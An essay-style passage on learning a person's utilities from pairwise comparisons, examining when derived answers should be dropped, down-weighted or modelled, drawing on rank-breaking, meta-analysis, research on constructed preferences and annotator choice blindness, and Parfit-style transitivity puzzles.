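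The same shrinkage made sense in Armstrong's five-comparison example, where a weight of 1 meant the person had compared A with C and preferred A only mildly. Ruth has made no such judgement about the sea and home. The learner supplied the 1 by default, and it contradicts the two answers she based her conclusion on.

The gap between the top and bottom outcomes shrinks more in longer chains. In a chain of ten outcomes with a weight of 1 on each step, the top is 9 points above the bottom. If the person then infers that the top outcome beats the bottom one, and the learner records this with a weight of 1, the gap falls to 1.8.

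The learner can avoid this by recording the inferred answer as an inequality, U(A) > U(D), with no target distance. Ruth's first two answers already satisfy it, so the gap stays at 2 instead of shrinking. But if she had compared the sea with home directly and only mildly preferred the sea, the inequality would not record how mild her preference was.

### Mistakes that spread

Suppose a friend showed Ruth photographs of a beautiful beach just before she compared the sea with the mountains, making y₁ too high by b. If she adds y₁ to y₂ to get y₃, then y₃ is also too high by b, and least squares leaves the full error in both the gap from A to B and the gap from A to D. If she had instead compared the sea with home directly, after the effect of the photographs had worn off, the error would have fallen to 2b/3 in the gap from A to B and b/3 in the gap from A to D.

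Counting derived answers as new evidence also makes a mistake harder to correct later. Suppose Ruth has compared the mountains with eight less attractive holidays, and uses y₁ to work out how far the sea is above each of them. All eight derived answers repeat the mistake in y₁. She then compares the sea with the mountains again, this time accurately. A learner that ignores the derived answers averages her two comparisons of the sea with the mountains, which leaves half of the mistake, while a learner that counts them keeps five sixths of it.

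Mistakes about the outcome in the middle of a chain can cancel out. If Ruth forgets how much it rains in the mountains, she overrates them. That makes y₁ too low and y₂ too high, and if she overrates them by the same amount both times, y₁ + y₂ is correct. Her conclusion about the sea and home can then be more accurate than either of the two answers it comes from. But if she remembers the rain when comparing the mountains with the sea and forgets it when comparing them with home, the error remains. Higgins and colleagues state the same condition for medicine, where a researcher who compares treatments A and C through B has to assume that B was the same treatment in both trials.

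### Comparisons that the learner derives

Sometimes the learner derives answers itself. If Ruth ranks five holidays, the learner can turn her ranking into ten pairwise comparisons, a step statisticians call rank-breaking. This does little harm to the estimates when the rankings are complete. For the usual model of noisy rankings, the 2017 paper *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* proves error bounds for rank-breaking that are comparable to those for a method that models each ranking as a whole.

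Partial rankings are riskier. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that if a learner extracts every pair from them and treats the pairs as independent, its estimates can stay wrong no matter how much data it collects.

In the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to each option's score, then picks from the remaining options in the same way. Suppose a holiday by the sea has a score of 4, and holidays in the mountains and at home have a score of 1 each. A learner asks many people with these scores which holiday they like least, and records each answer as two comparisons, one won by each of the other holidays. The sea comes last in 1 out of 15 answers, and the mountains and home in 7 out of 15 each, so in the records the sea beats the mountains seven times for every time it loses. The learner therefore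 estimates that the sea's score is 7 times the mountains' score, when it is 4 times, and further answers only make it more certain of the 7.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues, whose work Khetan and Oh build on, worked out which pairs are safe to use. The learner must find an item that the ranking places clearly above or below every other item, then compare it with everything below it. In Khetan and Oh's example with six items, 13 pairs follow from the partial ranking, but only 6 are safe. The question about the least-liked holiday yields no safe pairs. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) warns that keeping only safe pairs can greatly reduce accuracy.

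Derived pairs can still be useful for training. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots using choices between short clips of behaviour. Their method places each new clip in a ranked list by comparing it with the middle clip, then with the middle clip of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking a hundred clips takes fewer than 600 answers and yields 4,950 pairs. Training on all the pairs beat existing methods on most tasks, including methods that collected answers on unrelated pairs.

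Choi and colleagues argue that the list shows how strong preferences are, because a clip many places above another is probably much better. The number of places between two clips depends on which other clips are in the list, but because the method draws clips at random, a clip's place roughly indicates what share of all clips are worse. The experiments measured how well the robots performed, so they don't show that a learner should be as confident as it would be after 4,950 separate judgements.

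### Dropping or down-weighting derived answers

Armstrong's remedy is to leave out composite answers. If Ruth only added up her earlier answers, this loses nothing. Rücker and Schwarzer (2025), in *Trials and triangles*, describe the same approach as standard for trials of several treatments, where analysts compare each treatment with one baseline and derive the other differences. Machine-learning researchers sometimes drop pairs too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into pairs, but uses only some of them to prevent overfitting. If Ruth judged both steps again, however, dropping her answer loses information, and the variance of the gap from A to D is 2 instead of 1.

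A learner can also keep derived answers but give them less weight. Half weight is ideal if Ruth judged both steps again, because y₃ then has twice the variance of an ordinary answer. If she only added y₁ and y₂, half weight is still too much, and the learner will calculate a variance of 1 for the gap from A to D when the true variance is 2.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI down-weighted pairs when it trained InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human rankings. People ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Mixing these pairs freely into the training data made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged them. The drawback is that a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, even though it contains more judgements.

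Reviewers of medical trials face a similar choice. Axon, Dwan and Richardson (2023), in *Multiarm studies and how to handle them in a meta-analysis*, imagine a trial that compares two diet programmes with the same group of 52 people who got neither. Entering both comparisons in a meta-analysis counts those 52 people twice. A reviewer can split them into two groups of 26, but this only partly solves the problem because the comparisons remain correlated. Axon and colleagues recommend merging the two diet groups, which removes the double counting but hides any difference between the diets.

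Down-weighting is awkward in Armstrong's formula, which uses one number for both a preference's strength and its importance. Suppose the learner gives all three of Ruth's preferences a weight of 1, then halves the weight of the derived one. This makes the derived answer less important but also halves its target distance, and the gap from A to D falls from 4/3 to 5/4. The learner needs a separate number for reliability, which multiplies the squared error without changing the target. Singh and colleagues describe least squares with weights of this kind.

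### Modelling the shared errors

Ruth might also remember y₁ but judge the mountains against home again. Then y₃ − y₁ is a second, independent estimate of z, and y₃ adds nothing new about x. The best estimates are y₁ for x, with variance 1, and the average of y₂ and y₃ − y₁ for z, with variance ½. No single weight on y₃ can produce this result, because ordinary weighted least squares would adjust x and z by the same amount.

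Generalised least squares can account for the dependence between answers. It uses a covariance matrix, which records the variance of each answer's error and how much the errors in each pair of answers vary together. If Ruth simply added y₁ and y₂ to get y₃, those two answers completely determine the third, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. Rücker and Schwarzer use a generalised inverse for such matrices, which in this case gives the same result as dropping y₃.

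The matrix is hard to fill in. Rücker and Schwarzer note that medical studies rarely report enough information to do it, and with human judgements, the answers may not be enough to determine the entries. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models in which a person's momentary impression of an item affects every comparison involving it, and each comparison also has its own error. Since comparisons reveal only differences, different patterns of shared error can predict the same answers, so analysts have to add restrictions to choose between them. These models also need a lot of data. Cattelan's main example uses 303 students who compared six universities, whereas Armstrong's learner has one person whose attitudes may shift after the first question.

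A wrong guess about the correlations, such as assuming there are none, can make a learner too confident or too cautious. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026) reports a simulated test for differences between four styles of picture when there were none. With the correct covariance matrix, the test wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, as intended. Treating the errors as independent raised that rate to 11% when their correlation was −0.3 and lowered it to 0.02% when their correlation was 0.6. Positively correlated errors push all four measurements in the same direction, so they largely cancel when the test compares the styles.

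### Learning how the person reasons

A derived answer can also be evidence of how the person reasons, which Armstrong counts as a meta-preference in *Simple and composite partial preferences*. Ruth's inferred answer suggests she is willing to reason about holidays by transitivity. The learner could record this without adding to its evidence that she prefers the sea.

Ruth's answer wouldn't teach the learner much, though, because most people who preferred the sea to the mountains and the mountains to home would also conclude that they preferred the sea to home. The learner would find out more if Ruth refused to draw that conclusion. Armstrong's deliberation about the relic is also more informative, since it shows which considerations he thinks are relevant and how he weighs a risk of death against a certain death.

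To use this evidence, the learner needs Ruth's account of how she reached her answer, and a model of both her reasoning and her values. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, and their result applies here too. If Ruth chose to stay at home after all, she might have made a mistake in her reasoning, or she might prefer home to the sea when she compares them directly.

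### Discarding a direct preference by mistake

Every remedy depends on knowing how Ruth reached her answer, and the learner may get this wrong. If the learner mistakes a direct comparison of the sea with home for a derived one and discards it, the variance of the gap from A to B rises from 2/3 to 1, and the variance of the gap from A to D rises from 2/3 to 2.

The learner also loses its only check on the chain. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) treats a triangle of comparisons as the basic unit of inconsistency. Without a direct comparison of the sea with home, there is no triangle, and some set of utilities will fit Ruth's other two answers perfectly, whatever they are. If she would rather stay at home than go to the sea, the learner has discarded the answer that could have shown this. The learner also has nothing left to connect the sea with home if she later withdraws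 what she said about the mountains.

A learner that discarded every answer that agrees with the chain would remove all the added-up answers, but it would also lose many direct comparisons, because those often agree with the chain too. It would keep only Ruth's conflicting answers, which would make her look more erratic than she is.

Counting a derived answer as new evidence makes the learner overconfident, so it may stop asking too soon. Discarding a direct answer avoids this, because the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty stays accurate and gives it a reason to ask again. But Armstrong counts only first reactions, so a learner that discards Ruth's direct comparison of the sea with home may have to wait a week to get another.

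## Whether an answer was held beforehand or worked out on the spot

In his 1991 paper *Value Elicitation*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked what researchers are measuring when they ask people about their values. He began with two survey questions. One asks whether the respondent is very happy, pretty happy or not too happy these days. The other asks them to think of the last time in the past month that they tired easily, and to say how much they would have paid to avoid it that once. Most people have probably wondered whether they are happy before a researcher asks. Many people will also name a price for avoiding tiredness, although hardly anyone has thought of one before.

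Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions about where such answers come from. One is that people can state a value on any question, so a researcher only has to ask clearly. The other is that people hold a few basic values and derive everything more specific from them. Researchers who wrongly assume the first will read too much into the answers, while those who wrongly assume the second will dismiss opinions people really hold.

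Fischhoff's later work favours the second assumption. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from basic values. Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, makes this construction the third of four steps in answering: specifying the question, understanding its terms, deriving a value for that particular question, and expressing it publicly.

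This might seem to leave Armstrong's learner with very little, since it drops derived answers. But an answer can be new without being composite. If Ruth has never thought about lakes or cities, she can still picture a week in each and like the lake better, which Armstrong would count as a simple preference. She can also hold a composite preference for years:

| | One judgement in one model | Reasoning from other preferences |
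|---|---|---|
| Before anyone asks | Ruth has long liked the sea better than the mountains | Ruth inferred last summer that she prefers the sea to home, and remembers the conclusion |
| When someone asks | Ruth pictures a lake and a city for the first time, and likes the lake better | Ruth infers that she prefers the sea to home while her friend waits |

Armstrong wants simple comparisons, and his one-step hypotheticals often produce simple answers that people work out on the spot. Most of the psychological evidence is about whether people had an answer before they were asked. That evidence helps separate simple answers from composite ones only when an experiment also shows what people built their answers from.

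### One preference, two answers

Much of the evidence that people construct preferences comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews these experiments, including one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets such as these:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
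- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About 88% asked more for the second bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the first. Sellers seem to start from the most they could win and adjust downwards too little, while choosers give more weight to the odds.

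Slovic concludes that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people choose by using shortcuts rather than consulting a list of preferences they already hold. They may decide by the most important feature alone, ignore whatever the options share, or find an extra reason to favour one side. The rules of rational choice can also serve as reasons once somebody points them out. If Ruth's friend reminds her of her first two answers, transitivity gives her a reason, possibly her only one, to say "the sea".

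Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, say that measuring preferences people construct when asked is more like architecture than archaeology, and propose a "building code" for it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe every measurement of a preference as an intervention in how it forms. Armstrong's short prompts and his rule about first reactions limit that intervention, but they can't ensure that the preference existed beforehand.

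### Whether practice uncovers preferences

Economists disliked the experiments with bets because if they couldn't tell which bet a person prefers, they couldn't predict much else about that person. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the experiments. They designed new ones to address thirteen possible objections, but the reversals remained. About a decade later, other researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

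Plott came to think that this kind of practice uncovers preferences people had all along. In 1996 he called this the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are often mistakes, and their answers after experience with real stakes show what they want.

But someone who loses money every time they contradict themselves will learn to stop, whether or not they have a preference to discover. Both explanations predict that contradictions will fade, but they differ on where the answers should settle. If practice uncovers existing preferences, then two groups of similar people who start with different answers should end up with similar ones.

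### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec gave people different starting numbers before asking them to price things. In the first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number unrelated to the products' value. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something.

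The top fifth of students by number offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a student who would pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If she happens to agree to $25, she can work out that the better wine must be worth more than $25 to her. She has derived a price from an earlier answer that could easily have been different.

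The next experiments used an unpleasant noise, because it has no market price and people could hear a sample before naming one. In the third experiment, 90 students first said whether they would listen to the noise again for a sum made from three digits of their social security number. They then named the payment they wanted for each of three lengths of noise. Some priced the shortest first and others the longest first:

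| Length of the noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The students who began with the shortest noise asked for nearly two dollars more for every length than the other group did. Both groups had apparently set a first price with little to go on and adjusted the others from it, upwards in one group and downwards in the other. Within each column, the price always rises with the length of the noise, so either column alone would look as if the students already knew how much they disliked it.

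The fourth experiment bears on Plott's view. In small groups, 53 students bid for the chance to be paid to listen to the noise, after considering either 10 cents or $1. The three lowest bidders in each round heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but bids in the 10-cent groups did not approach those in the $1 groups. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. So the market led people within each group to agree on an arbitrary price. Plott could reply that nine rounds are too few and that nobody was penalised. There was also little to penalise, because the bids were already consistent.

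Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all their earlier choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it. So finding no circular preferences in a shopper's purchases doesn't show that she had preferences before she went shopping. Ruth's third answer likewise doesn't show that she held it before she was asked.

The arbitrary starting point affected some answers much more than others. After pricing the noise, the students in the third experiment ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their digits had no detectable effect on its rank. In another experiment, a low or high starting price had no clear effect on whether people would rather hear the noise or have a finger squeezed in a vice. Comparisons may therefore be more stable than amounts. If so, records of which outcome a person prefers would be more reliable than the strengths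 of preference that least squares requires.

The size of the effect is in doubt, because Maniadis, Tufano and List found a much weaker influence of the starting price when they repeated one of the noise experiments in 2014. But the influence of order in the table above does not depend on the social security numbers, and it is the better evidence that people derived later prices from earlier ones.

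### Values from separate pairs

People can also build an answer from values they learned on different scales. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2021), Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri had people learn by trial and error which symbol in a pair gave more points on average. In some pairs the prize was 10 points, which one symbol gave 75% of the time and the other 25%, so the symbols were worth 7.5 and 2.5 points on average. In other pairs the chances were the same but the prize was 1 point, so the symbols were worth 0.75 and 0.25. The experimenters then mixed up the pairs, and when people chose between the symbol worth 2.5 and the symbol worth 0.75, they tended to pick the one worth 0.75.

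They seem to have remembered how each symbol compared with its partner. The symbol worth 0.75 was the better one in its pair, and the symbol worth 2.5 was the worse one in its pair. Armstrong's rule for unlinked outcomes makes the same mistake because it gives every linked class the same average. The pair containing the symbol worth 2.5 gets utilities of 2.5 and −2.5, and the other pair gets 0.25 and −0.25, so the symbol worth 0.75 ends up 2.75 points above the one worth 2.5.

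The mistake became more common when the experimenters made the original pairs easier to learn. Practice within pairs taught people which symbol won in each pair, and this misled them once the pairs changed. A few rounds of comparing symbols across pairs, with feedback, would have helped more. People often lack such feedback in ordinary life. For example, someone who spends the summer by the sea never finds out what the other holiday they considered would have been like.

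No chain of comparisons connected the two pairs, but people answered the question anyway. A learner that assumes derived answers always come from valid chains would find no chain here, so it might treat the answer as a direct preference and give it full weight.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

Companies that train AI systems often pay people, called annotators, to say which of two responses is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if somebody switched their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses and, for half of the pairs, justified their choice on a separate page. On four of those pages, the worker saw the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

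The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments with photographs of faces had found it about as often. Several language models sorted the justifications by what they referred to, with manual checks:

| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 switches |
|---|---|
| The switch itself | 9% |
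| The response that the worker had chosen | 34.5% |
| The response that the worker had rejected | 21% |
| Neither response in particular | 35.5% |

At least some of the 91% of choices where workers missed the switch reflected a real judgement. In about a third of the cases, workers praised something that appeared only in the response they had originally chosen, so they had retained part of their first judgement. Others may have had a real preference but forgotten which text was which, since the page showed only one of them. Asking the workers to compare the same pairs again a week later would help to separate these possibilities. Wu lists repeat testing as future work.

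The 21% are harder to explain away. One worker chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. People can evidently give sincere reasons for a preference they did not express, and can also come to hold it. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people whose choices between faces had been switched later favoured the face they had first rejected, and switched answers on a political survey changed how people intended to vote.

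### Real preferences mixed with improvised ones

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the feedback AI companies collect mixes several kinds of answer, and that the field should find out which is which before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds:

- genuine preferences, which stay fairly stable
- constructed preferences, which depend on what the person happens to notice
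- non-attitudes, where the person has no opinion but answers anyway
- measurement artefacts, where the person misreads the task or the task is badly designed

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions bore little relation to their own answers months before.

In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator rated identical exchanges with an AI system at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

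These cases show that improvised answers exist, but they are weak evidence of how common such answers are, because the 44 were selected for being inconsistent. In a second dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The classification also depends partly on the content being rated. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that nobody has a basis for a preference about a greeting, so they treat unstable ratings of greetings as non-attitudes, though some may have been accidental mouse movements.

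Repeating a question also won't show whether Ruth held her answer beforehand or worked it out on the spot. If she adds up the same two earlier answers every time, she will always give the same derived answer. In Armstrong's violin example, a person's simple judgements of price vary with the time of day and the wording. A learner that kept only stable answers could therefore discard simple preferences and keep composite ones.

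### Comparing the direct answer with the chain

A learner may suspect that Ruth chose between the sea and home by chaining through the mountains. It can check whether her answer matches what the chain predicts. If she says she would rather stay at home, she probably did not use the chain, unless she misremembered one of her answers or made a slip. If she says "the sea", the learner finds out almost nothing, because with utilities of 5 for the sea and 1 for home, she would nearly always give that answer after a direct comparison too.

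Strengths are more informative, and medical statisticians have a method for comparing them. It is called node-splitting, and Dias and colleagues described it in 2010 for reviews that combine trials of several treatments. The "node" is the point in the statistical model that stands for the difference between two treatments, and the method splits it in two:

1. Estimate the difference between A and D using only trials that compared them head to head. Call this d, with variance v.
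2. Set those trials aside and estimate the same difference from all the others, for instance through B. Call this e, with variance w.
3. Take the gap between the two estimates, ω = d − e. Since different trials have independent errors, its variance is v + w.
4. If ω is more than about twice its standard deviation, √(v + w), the direct and indirect evidence conflict.

The reviewer then repeats this for every other pair with both kinds of evidence. At the usual 5% threshold, a reviewer who checks 40 pairs should expect about two false alarms.

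In Armstrong's triangle, the direct comparison puts A 1 point above C, and the chain through B puts it 2 points above. If each comparison has an error variance of 1, then v is 1, w is 2, and ω is −1 with a standard deviation of about 1.7. A gap that small could easily be chance, so three answers are too few to show that the person's preferences conflict.

Reviewers know which trials were head to head. That is exactly what the learner doesn't know about Ruth, so it has to use the method backwards and look for agreement that is too close. Take her three reported gaps again: y₁ from the sea to the mountains, y₂ from the mountains to home, and y₃ from the sea to home. If her true utilities are consistent and each fresh judgement has an independent error with a variance of 1, the variance of ω = y₃ − (y₁ + y₂) depends on where y₃ came from:

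| How Ruth reached y₃ | Variance of ω |
|---|---|
| Added up y₁ and y₂ | 0 |
| Remembered y₁ and judged the mountains against home again | 2 |
| Compared the sea with home directly | 3 |
| Judged both steps again | 4 |

An exact match therefore suggests that a person added up their answers, but how strongly depends on how often people do this. Suppose Ruth answers in whole points and her three answers match exactly. If she had compared the sea with home directly, they would match by luck about 23% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. If half of all people add up their answers to such questions, the chance that Ruth did is 1/(1 + 0.23), or about 81%. If only one in ten does, the chance is about 33%, and a learner that discards her answer will probably lose a direct comparison.

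The method is nearly useless for telling a direct comparison from a fresh judgement of both steps, because variances of 3 and 4 are so close. A learner would need about 190 separate triangles, all from people who answer in the same way, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody seems to have tried node-splitting on one person's preferences for this purpose.

Researchers have compared direct choices with chains of other answers to study consistency, not to find out which answers were derived. In the experiments with bets, someone who asks a higher price for the riskier bet seems committed to a chain: the riskier bet is worth its price, that price is higher than the safer bet's price, and the safer bet is worth its own price. The chain implies that they will choose the riskier bet, but they often choose the safer one. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the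 source of the inconsistency by adding a sum of money between the two prices and asking people to choose between it and each bet. If a person took the money instead of the riskier bet, they had set that bet's price too high.

Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. The other 90% came from the difference between pricing and choosing, mostly because people overpriced the riskier bet. So when a direct answer contradicts a chain of comparisons, a learner should first check whether it asked for every comparison in the same form.

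A similar failure occurred when people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked that programme. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. If someone says the costlier programme would match the cheaper one at $40 million, and it actually costs $55 million, a researcher can infer through a short chain of comparisons that they would choose the cheaper one. These chains implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. The chains were valid, but people gave money more weight when filling in a number than when choosing.

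### Changing one link

A learner could instead give Ruth news that changes her mind about one step in the chain and see whether her conclusion changes. If she reports strengths, the news has to affect only one of the two comparisons. News of rain in the mountains would affect both, and the effects would cancel when she adds them up. But suppose Ruth was imagining a hotel when she compared the mountains with the sea, and a friend's cabin when she compared them with home. If she hears that the cabin is damp, her preference for the mountains over home might fall from 3 points to 2. Her preference for the sea over home will then fall from 4 to 3 if she recalculates it, but should stay at 4 if she compared the sea with home directly.

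The test can still mislead. News that the cabin is damp may make her own dry flat more appealing, which would weaken even a direct preference for the sea. A derived preference may stay the same because she remembers the conclusion but has forgotten how she reached it. The learner could guard against the first mistake by also asking her to compare a city with home, since the cabin has no bearing on that comparison. If that preference shifts just as much, the news has changed how she feels about home.

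Asking Ruth before and after the news also breaks Armstrong's rule about first reactions. A researcher can avoid this by telling half of a large group about the cabin and asking each person only once. The difference between the halves would show how much people in general rely on the chain, but not whether Ruth does. It could also supply the share of people who add up their answers, which the learner needed above.

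Ariely and colleagues in effect ran a version of this test on prices. In their fifth experiment, people heard three different noises and considered a different sum before pricing each one. Half considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half considered the same sums in reverse. Everyone had seen all three sums by the time they priced the third noise, but those who had begun with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, against 45 cents for those who had begun with 10. Changing the first answer had changed the third, even though the two answers were about different noises. The same change had no clear effect on the choice between the noise and the vice, so people probably did not derive that choice from their prices.

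Animal psychologists use a similar test to tell habits from deliberate actions. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness away from the lever, and then see whether the rat still presses. A rat that presses less must have been acting partly on what it expected to get. For chains of human preferences like Ruth's, the test is still only a proposal. Research on choice blindness suggests another way to run it, which is to tell Ruth falsely that she earlier preferred the mountains to the sea. Besides deceiving her, this might change the values the learner is trying to find, because people sometimes adopt preferences that others attribute to them.

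### Response times and thinking aloud

Response time alone doesn't show whether Ruth derived her answer. Reasoning through the mountains should take longer than picturing two holidays, but people also choose slowly when the question is long, when the options are new to them, and when they like two options about equally. Economists have used response times to estimate how strong a preference is. A quick answer can also be a derived one, because a conclusion that Ruth reached years ago can come to mind at once. A learner would have to compare her time with her times on direct comparisons that were equally close and familiar, which requires already having identified those comparisons as direct. In Wu's experiment, the time people took to write a justification did not distinguish the undetected switches from the genuine choices.

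Recording what people look at may be more useful. In 1989 David Schkade and Eric Johnson used a computer program to measure how long people looked at the payoffs and probabilities of bets. When people produced reversals, they had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs while pricing than while choosing. When they didn't, the share differed little. This supports the idea that they worked out the two answers from different information. A similar program could hide the details of each holiday until Ruth asks to see them. If she opens the page about the mountains before choosing between the sea and home, she is probably using the mountains in her answer, but if she doesn't, she may still be remembering what she thinks of them.

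The learner could also ask Ruth to think aloud. Psychologists have done this with people deciding how much they would pay for environmental protection, and Armstrong did something similar in writing when he worked through the case of the relic. If Ruth says, "Well, I'd take the sea over the mountains, and the mountains over staying here," the learner can tell that she worked out her answer on the spot. Only this test could reveal a chain of comparisons the learner hadn't thought of, such as one involving last year's trip to a lake.

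People don't always give the true reasons for their choices. Wu describes a 1977 experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and the reasons they gave were about the stockings. Those shoppers explained their choices afterwards, as Wu's annotators did. Asking people to speak while they choose leaves them less time to invent a reason, but it may also make them deliberate when they would otherwise have reacted quickly, so that the test itself produces the composite answer it was meant to detect.

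Ruth's account would be more convincing if another test supported it. Suppose she says she compared the sea with home by way of the mountains. If the news about the cabin later weakens her preference for the sea over home but not her preference for a city over home, the learner has good reason to treat her answer as derived. If the news changes nothing, she may have made up the chain to justify a preference she already had.

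## When a chain of comparisons contradicts the direct judgement

If Ruth says she would rather stay at home than go to the sea, the learner has three inconsistent answers. Least squares would spread the disagreement over all three, as if it were measurement error. Moral philosophers have collected cases that are harder to explain as error, in which people accept every comparison in a chain but reject the comparison it implies. Many still do so after long thought.

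### Mere addition

Derek Parfit presented the best-known case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015) gives a version with numbers, in which a life at level 100 is excellent and a life at level 1 is barely worth living. World A contains ten billion people at level 100. World A+ contains the same people, still at level 100, and enough others at level 1 (990 billion, for example) to bring the average below 2.

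| World | First 10 billion people | Other 990 billion | Average | Total, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Do not exist | 100 | 1 |
| A+ | 100 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The argument has three steps:

1. A+ adds people whose lives are worth living and leaves everyone else as they were, so A+ is at least as good as A.
2. Z has the same people as A+, a higher average and perfect equality, so Z is better than A+.
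3. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

Most people who compare A with Z directly prefer A. Parfit called the opposite view the repugnant conclusion. It holds that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

The second step takes 98 points from each of the first ten billion people, and some readers hesitate to accept that. A longer chain can make the loss at each step smaller. It starts with ten billion people at level 100, adds ten billion at level 50, and then puts everyone at 76, slightly above the average. Each later round repeats this in the same proportions. After 15 rounds there are about 330 trillion people, all below level 2, and nobody has lost more than about a quarter of their level in any one round.

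### Milder pain for more people

Spectrum arguments apply the same method to suffering. In an example from a reader of Armstrong's *Integral versus differential ethics*, it seems better to torture one person for 50 years than to torture 100 people very slightly less painfully for 50 years minus one second. That seems better than torturing 10,000 people slightly less painfully again, for 50 years minus two seconds. After about 1.6 billion such steps, each person suffers a tiny pain for one second, and the number of people has more than three billion digits. By transitivity, the 50 years of torture are better than all these trivial pains, but few people would agree if asked directly.

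Another reader suspected that this direct judgement was unreliable. When they tried to judge the two outcomes as wholes, they relied on intuitions from ordinary life, where the number of people is small enough to imagine and nobody can be confident that causing suffering will prevent more of it elsewhere.

Armstrong offered a different reason to side with the chain, at least when the smaller harm is still serious. Suppose the choice is between 50 years of torture for one person and half a second of it for each of ten billion people. Sparing the one person looks right. But if the same choice came up 3.2 billion times, always sparing that person would give all ten billion people 50 years of torture each, while always choosing the other way would give 50 years to at most 3.2 billion people. Armstrong conceded that the argument doesn't apply to specks of dust that arrive a week apart, because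 they never add up to anything worse for anyone. He also noted that it has no counterpart in population ethics.

### The self-torturer

In both arguments so far, someone ranks outcomes for other people. In Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle, a man has conflicting preferences about his own life. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0, which is off, to 1,000, and each is so close to the last that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may move up one setting, and he receives $10,000 each time he does, but he can never move back down.

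Each week he prefers to move up, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. After a thousand weeks he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

One reply is that he misjudges the steps. Suppose living at the top setting is as bad for him as losing $50 million. Each step then costs him $50,000 on average, five times what he is paid, so some steps must leave him worse off even though he cannot tell which. The row of coffee cups has the same structure, with sugar in place of pain. But this reply assumes that the pain at the top is the sum of a thousand small amounts, and anyone who thinks an unfelt difference cannot make a person worse off will reject that assumption.

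Quinn thought the man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will still prefer to take one more step when he gets there.

### Trusting the steps or the whole

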